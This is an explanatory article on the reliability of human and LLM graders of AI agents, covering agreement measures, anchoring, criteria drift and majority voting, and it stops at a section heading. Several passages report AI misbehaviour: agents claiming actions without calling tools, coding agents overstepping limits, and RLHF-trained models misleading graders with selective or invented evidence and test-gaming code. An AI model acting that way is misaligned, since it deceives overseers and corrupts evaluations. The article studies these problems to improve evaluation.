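# How reliable human judgement is in evaluating AI agents, and how to divide the work with LLM judges

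## Where people enter the evaluation of an AI agent, and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and choosing each step based on what the last one returned. To evaluate an agent, a team gives it tasks and grades what it does. A short program can do some of the grading, such as checking whether software passes its tests. But agents also produce long free text with no single correct version, which a person or an LLM has to read and judge. People once did all of this reading, but LLMs now do much of it. Some people still grade from scratch, while others check the LLM's grades or write the criteria it should use.

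### One report, three things to grade

Suppose a user asks an agent for a cited report on the semiconductor shortage. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how such a system works. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether it needs more. A separate agent then adds the citations.

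The obvious thing to grade is the final output, the report that the user reads. Graders can judge whether it covers the question, whether its facts are right, and whether its sources are trustworthy.

Behind the report lies the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations. In an early version of Anthropic's system, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Waste of that kind may leave no mark on the finished text, and neither may worse faults. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 trajectories of research agents and marked the stretches in which an agent committed itself to a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its answer. Of the runs that succeeded, 36.9% contained at least one such error. Bousetouane (2026),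 in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, describes agents that claimed to have logged or updated something without ever calling the tool for it. (Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software in that study, though anyone can check a missing tool call against the record.)

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) warns that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Graders can still search the trajectory for unsupported claims, as long as they do not insist on a prescribed sequence of steps.

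The smallest unit of evaluation is the individual claim. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that a report can score well overall even when individual citations in it can't be verified. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each sentence separately, with labels such as "hallucination" for a sentence that the agent's own material does not support. Its LLM-based method found mistakes in about 31% of 193 sentences sampled from the agent that assembles the final report in one leading open-source system.

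### Why a machine shares the work

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output or trajectory. Anthropic's judge for research reports grades each report in a single call, with a prompt that contains a rubric of five criteria: factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. It returns scores between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail. Anthropic also tried using several judges for the separate parts, but found the single call more consistent and closer to human judgement. However, Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each criterion in its 2026 guide, so the better arrangement probably depends on the task.

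Teams use LLM judges because reading trajectories is slow. In the study by Wang and colleagues, seven experts each spent more than 300 hours reading, checking and settling labels. That comes to at least 45 minutes of expert time per trajectory, even though language models had already proposed where the errors were. A developer who changes a prompt every day cannot wait that long. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits of using LLM judges in the related field of search evaluation: almost instant labels, lower cost, larger test sets and more frequent tests. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to label search results for Bing.

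People still notice problems that automated evaluations weren't designed to check for. Anthropic's human testers saw that early agents kept choosing content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower. The developers then added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts.

### Five positions for a person

The possible roles for a person differ mainly in what that person has seen by the time of the decision.

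In blind grading, the person grades the report on semiconductors before seeing any machine verdict on it, so the verdict cannot influence the grade. An LLM judge may grade the same report, but the two grades are compared only afterwards. Hirsch and colleagues checked their method this way, with two annotators labelling each sentence independently and a third deciding where they differed. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects that blind grading also leaves the expert without support in the hard job of turning a long answer to a complex task into one number.

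In verify-and-correct review, the LLM judge grades the report first, and a person then reads the report with that grade visible and confirms or changes it. The University of New Hampshire blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes how teams often feed the corrections back to the judge as examples. The known dangers are anchoring, where seeing the grade first pulls the reviewer's judgement towards it, and rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve grades without checking the report closely enough to find errors.

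A person can also write the criteria before there is any verdict to approve. For the semiconductor report, an expert might require that it distinguish the car-chip crisis of 2021 from the supply problems of 2025. Dietz calls such a required piece of information a nugget. A matcher, usually an LLM, then decides only whether each report meets that requirement. The expert may well look at sample reports while writing the criteria, but sees no machine-generated assessment of what matters. Bousetouane proposes something similar for whole trajectories and contrasts it with two older arrangements from the study of automation, in which a person either takes part in each decision or monitors a running system and steps in when something goes wrong.

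Under routing, the machine grades everything and a rule selects the cases that a person decides, such as those where two judges disagree or one reports low confidence. Wang and colleagues used a mixed form in which two LLMs proposed error locations, experts verified every proposal against the full trajectory, and people decided the disputed, low-confidence and borderline cases in a further round. Whether the person sees the machine's verdict on a routed case is a separate choice, which a description of the process can easily omit. If the rule uses only confidence, a report that the judge grades wrongly but with high confidence never reaches a person.

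In the last position, people label a sample. The LLM judge grades, say, 5,000 reports, and people grade 200 of them without seeing its verdicts. The team uses their labels to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and corrects the agent's overall score accordingly, but leaves the individual verdicts on the other 4,800 reports unchanged. The 200 reports must be chosen at random, because a sample of hard cases would overstate the judge's error rates.

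Teams combine these positions. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to LLM graders that apply criteria written by its product team, and people periodically check the graders' calibration.

### Reliability and validity

A grade is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give it again. It is valid if it measures what matters, which for the semiconductor report means something like whether a reader could safely act on it. Grades can be reliable without being valid, as they would be if a judge always picked the first answer it was shown. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 out of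 1, but the order of the answers strongly affected their verdicts. For Qwen 3 8B, the share of wins for one of the two positions was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

People can fail in the same way. Two graders who both reward confident prose will agree about a fluent report whose citations are wrong.

Validity is harder to establish because it belongs to the interpretation of scores in a particular context, not to the grader itself. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from measurement theory and criticises the habit of treating a judge as permanently validated. The results of Norman and colleagues support this criticism. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chat answers, but twentieth on one that tests whether a judge can recognise the objectively correct answer.

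### Measuring agreement

Most evidence about graders comes from comparing two sets of verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Suppose a person and an LLM judge each grade 100 runs of the research agent.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 86 | 5 | 91 |
| Person fails | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

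They agree on 86 + 4 = 90 runs, so raw agreement is 90%. That sounds good until one asks what two careless graders would achieve. Each of the two passes 91% of runs. If both handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of runs and both fail 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%, and so agree on 83.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the graders fill:

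κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value is low here because nearly all the agreement is on easy passes. Of the 14 runs that at least one grader failed, both failed only 4. If the same ten disagreements had occurred in a set where half the runs were bad, with 45 joint passes and 45 joint fails, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. A judge that passed every run without reading it would have a kappa of zero, even though it would agree with this person 91% of the time, more often than the real judge does.

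This effect has long been a problem in medicine. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the data while keeping the seven disagreements raised kappa to 0.77.

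The same effect appears in agent evaluation wherever failures are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the low values to how kappa behaves when events are rare, since raw agreement was high. That explanation is correct, but the results still cannot show that the judge is able to detect these violations. A kappa below zero means that the judge and the annotators flagged the same run less often than chance predicts, which for a rare violation means almost never.

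Some researchers drop kappa when the data are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients. One of them, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the raw agreement minus 1. In the example above, it is 0.80 for the real judge and 0.82 for the judge that passes everything, so it does not show the fault that kappa shows. Reporting all four cells of the table is safer than reporting any single coefficient.

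When one set of verdicts can stand as the truth, two further measures separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that a grader passes, and specificity the share of truly bad items that it fails. If the person in the example is right every time, the judge has a sensitivity of 86/91, or 95%, and a specificity of 4/9, or 44%: it lets through more than half of the bad reports. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose judges by the average of these two numbers, because neither of them moves with the proportion of bad items in the test set. They also show what the errors do to a comparison:

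measured pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

For the agent in the example, whose true pass rate is 91%, the errors cancel and the judge's pass rate is also 91%. For a weaker agent with a true pass rate of 60%, the same judge would give 79%, so a real gap of 31 points would appear as 12. The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both agents and that the person's labels are correct. The second assumption is doubtful for research reports. When Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences, the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other before a third settled their disputes. The LLM method reached 0.62 against the settled labels. With so few sentences, the difference between the two figures means little.

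Often a team only wants to know which of several agents is best. Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Dietz and colleagues compared human and LLM rankings of 60 search systems and found a tau of 0.84, meaning the rankings disagreed on roughly 8% of pairs. When they reordered each system's results using the LLM judge's own grades, tau was 0.63 and the rankings disagreed on 18% of pairs. A high tau is weak evidence that single verdicts agree. The same paper cites work on conversational systems in which the ranking of systems matched the human one perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

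### The claim that position decides

Dietz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that badly designed tasks can make human judgements ineffective or even misleading. In 2026 Dietz wrote that how an evaluation includes a person determines whether the result is "a real quality signal or expensive theater". On this view, adding an expert does not guarantee a useful evaluation, and having a person check and correct a machine's judgements may add little to them.

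The 2026 paper does not test this causal claim. It presents a prototype for writing criteria, without a user study, and bases its case against the other designs on earlier research. A proper test would give comparable people the same outputs, vary only what they see first, and count how many known errors they catch. The 2025 paper suggests two versions: comparing labels people made alone with labels they made by checking an LLM's, and planting wrong labels to see whether reviewers object. The claim would be weaker if people caught as many errors in either order, or if their expertise and available time mattered much more than where they entered the evaluation. Cost could also weaken it in practice, since a team with a fixed budget may learn more from many quick reviews than from a few careful blind grades.

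## How reliable human graders are on their own

Teams usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people who graded alone. Most agent outputs have no better answer key for checking the people themselves, so researchers use a weaker test: whether two or more people who graded the same outputs agree. Low agreement means that some verdicts are wrong or that the graders were answering different questions. High agreement shows that the verdicts are reliable but not that they are valid, since graders can agree and all be wrong.

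"Blind" has two meanings in these studies. Some researchers hide who or what produced the output, and others hide the machine's verdict on it. A study can do one without the other, and only hiding the verdict protects graders against anchoring on it.

### Agreement on agent runs

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer stay safe over long tasks. In one case a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads", and a safe agent finds out who these people are before it pays. Two annotators read 216 complete trajectories from three models without seeing the machine evaluator's verdicts. They labelled each one safe, unsafe or failed in execution, and agreed on 210 of them (97%). Going by the benchmark's overall results, about a third of these models' runs were safe. That would put chance agreement near 56%, so kappa was probably also high, near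 0.94.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result. It studies a marketing assistant built from eight agents, in which an automatic check decides whether each new version may be released. Two independent evaluators judged a sample of 60 test cases, 20 that the check had failed and 40 that it had passed, without seeing the check's verdicts. They agreed on 83.3% of cases, but kappa was only 0.359. The published figures imply that one evaluator rejected 12 answers and the other 6, and that both rejected only 4. They therefore disagreed on 10 of the 14 answers that at least one of them rejected.

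Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Maiorano's sample contained few rejections. With the same ten disagreements in an evenly balanced set, kappa would have been 0.67. A real difference would remain, since Maiorano's evaluators disagreed on one case in six and Chen and colleagues' annotators on one in 36. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a written criterion for each case, for example that the agent must notice the undefined group before it tries to book, while Maiorano's evaluators gave one verdict on a whole answer. The tasks and the people also differed, so the comparison cannot prove that the written criteria caused the higher agreement.

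Agreement can be even higher when a criterion requires almost no judgement. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of agents on professional tasks, three raters checked computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules, and pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The criteria may still miss what a client would care about. This may also be true of the safety study, where language models drafted the criteria and human experts approved them before the two annotators began.

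### Agreement on professional and medical work

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had professionals compare deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. The tasks came from 44 occupations and took a professional seven hours on average. Graders saw the request and the reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. A comparison took over an hour on average, yet the graders agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time.

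That figure is weaker than it looks, because the measure gives partial credit. The researchers scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and defined agreement as

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

If one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, this therefore counts as half an agreement. Two graders choosing at random would reach 50% agreement if they never declared a tie, and 56% if they used all three verdicts equally often. The experts' agreement was thus between a third and two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Chance agreement is even higher for weak models, because they lose most comparisons.

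*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement on a similar kind of work. Agents attempted 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a reasonable client would accept the result. But the best agent at the time produced acceptable work in only 2.5% of projects, which is lower than the 5.6% rate of disagreement, and evaluators who rejected everything without looking at it would have agreed perfectly. When evaluators instead compared the work of two agents on a three-way scale, agreement fell to 56.9%, while random choice would give 33%. Most of these disagreements were about whether one agent's work was noticeably better at all, and evaluators preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases.

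The largest body of data comes from medicine. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, includes a set in which physicians decided whether a model's reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. Since they judged criteria as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

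| Study | What the graders decided | Agreement | Kappa or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether an output meets an objective criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether a trajectory meets a written safety criterion | 97.2% | about 0.94 (estimate) |
| Maiorano | Whether to accept an answer | 83.3% | 0.36 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply meets a medical criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 (estimate) |
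| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which professional deliverable is better | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | at most about 0.4 (estimate) |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which agent did better, or neither | 56.9% | about 0.36 (estimate) |

The last four values are close partly by coincidence, since the studies used different scales and the estimates are rough. Still, trained people seem to agree only moderately beyond chance when a verdict calls for judgement.

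One clinical study is an exception. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians rated the overall quality of 40 agent runs on interactive medical tasks from 1 to 7, without knowing which model they were watching. They reached a kappa of 0.82, but this version of kappa weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a one-point difference counts only 1/36 as much as a six-point difference. The clinicians also used descriptions of the scale that the researchers had fixed in advance. Their intraclass correlation was 0.88, compared with the 0.43 that *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites for clinicians in MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It rises when the items vary widely in quality, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

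### What makes graders disagree

Differences in how strict or lenient physicians are explain little of the variation in HealthBench's labels. Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation into parts and found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from how a particular physician read a particular reply against a particular criterion. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a team that looks for one bad grader to explain its disagreements will often not find one.

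Agreement depends more on the quality of the work being graded. The physicians mostly agreed about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over those in between. Some of this pattern arises because the study used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement, but the pattern held in a check that excluded each case's own votes. Patwardhan and colleagues also found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's. As agents approach professional standard, more of their work falls in the range where people disagree, so a figure for human reliability measured on older, weaker agents will overstate how reliably people grade newer, stronger ones.

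Graders also disagree more when information is missing. A separate group of physicians had marked which HealthBench conversations lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, and which involved questions that medicine itself leaves open. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with missing or unclear information, compared with 13.4% of those with genuine medical uncertainty and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, each grader has to imagine the rest of the case, and they imagine it differently. When the evidence is inconclusive, physicians can agree that a good reply should say so. Writing fuller tasks could reduce disagreement, but the gain would be limited because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation.

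The wording of the criterion had a smaller effect. Criteria that required a value judgement, such as whether advice was appropriate, produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. The study found no effect of the physician's specialty, but this was a weak test because specialties were guessed from the cases each physician had received.

### How a careful grader still gets it wrong

#### Evidence that the grader misses or never sees

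The projects in the *Remote Labor Index* took human freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on each agent's attempt, with a limit of 20. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that an evaluator can go straight to a major flaw without working through a long checklist. That is true of rejections, which need only one serious flaw. But to accept a deliverable, the evaluator has to be confident that it has no serious flaw, so haste should produce wrong acceptances more often than wrong rejections. Mazeika and colleagues did audit every accepted deliverable.

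Omissions are particularly hard to notice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical answers, compared the grades that two independent groups of physicians gave the same responses. The cases with the lowest agreement were often broadly plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. A grader who knows the medicine may fill in the missing step while reading and give the answer credit for it.

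Sometimes the text of an answer doesn't contain the evidence a grader needs. In Maiorano's sample, the automatic check had failed 16 answers for arriving too slowly and 4 for taking a wrong path through the agents, and neither fault is visible in the text. The published figures imply that one evaluator rejected 6 of these 20 answers and the other only 2. The evaluators can't fairly be accused of inattention, but a team that used their judgements as its reference would conclude that the check was wrong.

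#### One score for many qualities

To give a single overall grade, graders have to weigh qualities against one another, and they usually don't say how they did it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two experts can notice the same strengths and faults in these models' work and still rank the models in opposite orders.

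Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading criteria separately with detailed checklists, but gave them up because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below what a professional would deliver. Their evaluators instead made one holistic judgement, as reviewers of papers and grants do, and wrote a justification for it. How well a checklist works depends largely on whether anyone can write down in advance what makes the work good, which is easier for a tax calculation than for a logo.

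*HERA* (2026), a study of an agent that measures quantum devices, used both methods. An expert graded the agent's individual claims as correct, partly correct or wrong. He also gave each session two overall grades, and one was for how much supervision he would give the agent next time. The options ranged from handing it the equipment and reading the draft to not leaving it alone with the apparatus. A grade like this is easier to interpret than a 4 out of 7 because it describes a decision the grader might have to make.

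#### Time and fatigue

The expert in *HERA* graded 151 claims in about 8 to 12 hours over two days, or three to five minutes per claim. His attention probably slipped at times. Comparing two graders can't isolate such slips, because a momentary lapse and a settled difference of opinion both appear as a mismatch. Giving the same person the same item twice can separate them.

No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, so the effect of momentary lapses there is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas use pathology to suggest how large it could be. In one study, pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy again after an interval repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. Fatigue is only one possible cause, but the result shows that a person's first verdict on a borderline item can be a poor predictor of their second.

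#### Expertise

People miss errors that take specialist training to spot, so studies of professional work recruit graders carefully. OpenAI's experts had 14 years of experience on average and had passed an interview, a training course and a quiz. They still agreed only 70.8% of the time, which suggests that expertise equips people to judge the work but doesn't settle their disagreements. Physicians disagree too. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each HealthBench physician against colleagues who had judged the same reply, using the macro-averaged F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The physicians averaged 0.672, and an open model with 31 billion parameters reached 0.698. When people agree this little, a model can match them as well as they match each other and still make many mistakes.

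#### Polish and length

Fluent, well-formatted work looks competent, and it often is. The experts in OpenAI's study openly took structure, style and appearance into account. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its calculations, inspect its layouts and avoid excess verbosity, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also removed the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. A client would object to those squares too, so the gain isn't evidence that the experts were fooled.

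Length raises a similar problem. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases, each with criteria written by physicians. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it adjusts scores for reply length because length can influence automated evaluation. In the original HealthBench, physicians did not disagree significantly more about longer replies, but they may still have shared a preference for length, which would not affect their agreement.

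*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether graders mistake persuasiveness for quality, using questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that rewards a model for answers that people approve of. The researchers used it to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then asked graders to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. After training, graders approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which graders accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned to present selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests a grader was likely to try.

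The models in that experiment are now several generations old, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. The later studies of professional and medical work compare finished systems, so they do not measure how training for approval changes those systems. They do show that good work is harder to grade consistently than bad work. The experiment by Wen and colleagues also indicates that training for approval can itself cause graders' errors. If so, those errors will be concentrated in whatever graders tend not to check.

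### Standards that change during grading

Graders may also change their criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggested evaluation criteria and asked them to mark a model's outputs as good or bad. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, adding new ones after seeing unexpected failures and reinterpreting old ones as they saw more examples.

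A grader's standards can drift while grading. Suppose someone grading reports on the semiconductor shortage passes the first twenty, then reads one that dates every supply figure and realises how misleading undated figures are in a market that changes within months. From then on, the grader fails any report with undated figures. The later standard is probably better, but the first twenty grades are no longer comparable with the rest. If one agent's reports came first and another's came later, drift alone could make the second agent look worse. A second grader who read the reports in a different order would disagree with the first, even if both ended up with the same standards.

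The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that drift happens but not how often it changes a verdict. Still, it undermines the idea that a team can write complete criteria before looking at any outputs. A reasonable procedure is to grade a trial batch, settle the criteria, and then grade everything in random order, including the trial batch. Fixed descriptions of the scale, like those in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, also limit how far a standard can move during grading, but they prevent graders from acting on what they learn along the way.

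### Maintainers and code that passed its tests

Software offers an unusual chance to compare human judgement with an automatic result. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check whether an agent's code change, or patch, solves each of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch and, if not, gave their main reason.

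The reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Many rejections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. By reading the code, reviewers also found more serious faults that the tests had missed. Some patches broke something else, and others did not fix the problem at all. The result is weak evidence of what current agents can do, because the models were released in 2024 and 2025 and, as METR stresses, the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

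METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which patches were human-written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, yet rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. They often agreed with the original decision about how good a patch was, but disagreed about whether it was quite good enough. A yes-or-no verdict turns a small difference near the threshold into a complete disagreement. Some rejections may also have happened because the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, or because project standards had changed since the original merge, which would be criteria drift over years.

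To adjust for this noise, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets a score of 50%. In the terms of sensitivity and specificity, the division assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also let through 10% of bad patches, the share of good ones, *q*, would follow from

0.34 = 0.68 × *q* + 0.10 × (1 − *q*)

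and *q* would be 41%, not 50%. The 68% itself rests on so few patches that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 80%. Neither problem removes the large gap between the tests and the maintainers, but both make the adjusted figures less precise than they appear.

The reviews were not fully blind, either. The maintainers did not know who had written a patch, but METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, to make up for the missing checks. They were told this about every patch, so it could not favour one model over another. It could have made them more lenient overall, in which case the true rejection rate would be even higher.

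A maintainer's decision about a patch also reflects more than whether the code is correct. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) studied patches that coding agents had submitted to projects on GitHub and found that a patch's success depended on fitting into the project's review habits as well as on the quality of the code. Fitting in is part of what makes an agent useful to a project, but its influence makes the maintainer's decision a less reliable measure of whether the code works.

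### What a majority vote can repair

If single graders are unreliable, the natural remedy is to ask several and take the majority. This works well when their errors are independent. If each of three graders is right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

With five graders, the figure is 94.2%. Voting removes momentary lapses, misread sentences and misclicks, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same report.

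On hard items, the same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single grader. If each grader has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle citation error, a majority of three will notice it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. A better rule for such errors is to let any one grader raise an objection and then have someone check it. This catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

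Shared errors are worse, because adding graders doesn't correct them. Suppose that one report in ten contains an invented figure that looks normal, so no grader checks it. On the other nine tenths, each grader is right eight times out of nine. Individual accuracy is still 80%, but a majority vote of three graders now reaches only 87%, and no number of graders can exceed 90%. An agreement study would nevertheless rate these graders as more reliable than equally accurate graders with independent errors. Two of them would agree on 82% of reports instead of 68%, because they always agree on the reports they both miss.

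The studies above use repeated grading in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues took the majority of three evaluations, and their additional audit of accepted work could catch work that two evaluators had wrongly accepted, but not work they had wrongly rejected. OpenAI had three graders compare each of a model's three attempts at a task, which gave nine comparisons per task. Over 220 tasks that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, enough to estimate its average win rate fairly well even though a single comparison is unreliable. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so a majority vote could almost never settle a disagreement.

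### Disagreement that is not an error

A majority vote also assumes that there is one right verdict, but physicians can disagree even when they have all read a reply correctly. One may want the reply to send a patient with mild symptoms to a doctor, while another may worry more about needless alarm. The HealthBench paper lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the causes of disagreement, along with ambiguous criteria and differences of interpretation. If a benchmark reduces such a case to one label, a model whose answer matches the minority view gets the same mark as a model that is wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recommend keeping the full distribution of votes, or at least reporting results separately for the cases on which physicians agree and those on which they don't. *HERA* similarly reports the second expert's grades beside the first expert's and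 never averages the two.

The argument is easily overused to excuse careless grading. The HealthBench data also support it less than one might expect. Disagreement rose where the graders lacked information, which a team can sometimes supply, but not where medicine itself was uncertain. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, however, and differences in values could account for some of it.

Having the same people grade the same replies again would help to distinguish noise from real disagreement. If a physician reverses an earlier verdict on the same reply, that is noise. If two physicians each repeat their own verdicts and still disagree with each other, they are judging by different standards, and more votes won't remove the disagreement. Someone then has to decide whose standard the agent should meet. Mazeika and colleagues decided this in advance by telling evaluators to judge as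 a reasonable client would, rather than by their own taste.

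## Seeing the machine's verdict first

In verify-and-correct review, people change the LLM judge's verdict only where it is wrong, which seems much easier than grading alone. But their grades then depend partly on the judge's, and studies differ widely on how strongly they do and whether this makes the grades better or worse.

### Anchoring and what it does to agreement

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. People who have just seen a value tend to start from it and adjust their own estimate, usually not far enough. The value doesn't have to be informative. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one version, participants produced the number themselves by tossing two dice. (LLM judges may have the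 same weakness, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests by showing them a randomly drawn earlier score.)

A judge's verdict is a far better guide than a pair of dice, so it can be sensible to move towards it. Researchers measure the size of the move as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

A grader who would give a report 40 points, sees that the judge gave it 80, and settles on 60 has a weight of 0.5. In a pass-or-fail verdict nobody can move halfway, so anchoring appears as a share of verdicts that flip. Suppose that people and the judge agree on a share *a* of items when people grade blind. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict adopt it on a share *w* of the remaining items. Then

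observed agreement = *a* + *w*(1 − *a*)

In the earlier example of 100 agent runs, a person and a judge agreed on 90, and kappa was 0.39. If the person had seen the judge's verdicts first and adopted them on six of the ten disagreements, agreement would have risen to 96%. If three of those six labels had changed from pass to fail and three from fail to pass, kappa would have risen to 0.76. The judge's measured specificity, the share of bad runs that it fails, would have risen from 44% to 78%, although the judge had not changed.

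Agreement rates from verify-and-correct review are therefore hard to interpret on their own. If reviewers agree with a judge on 96% of items, they might have reached the same verdicts without seeing the judge's. Or they might have agreed on only 60% of items without seeing them, and adopted the judge's verdict on nine tenths of the rest. Only blind grades can distinguish these cases.

Anchoring doesn't always make the reviewers' grades worse. Let *r* be the share of blind disagreements in which the judge is right. If reviewers adopt its verdict equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

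change in the reviewers' accuracy = *w*(1 − *a*)(2*r* − 1)

With the figures above, accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points if the judge is right in 70% of disagreements and falls by 2.4 points if it is right in 30%. Agreement rises by six points in both cases. The quality of the grades depends on whether the judge is usually right where people would have disagreed with it, and whether reviewers can tell when it is wrong.

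### Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels

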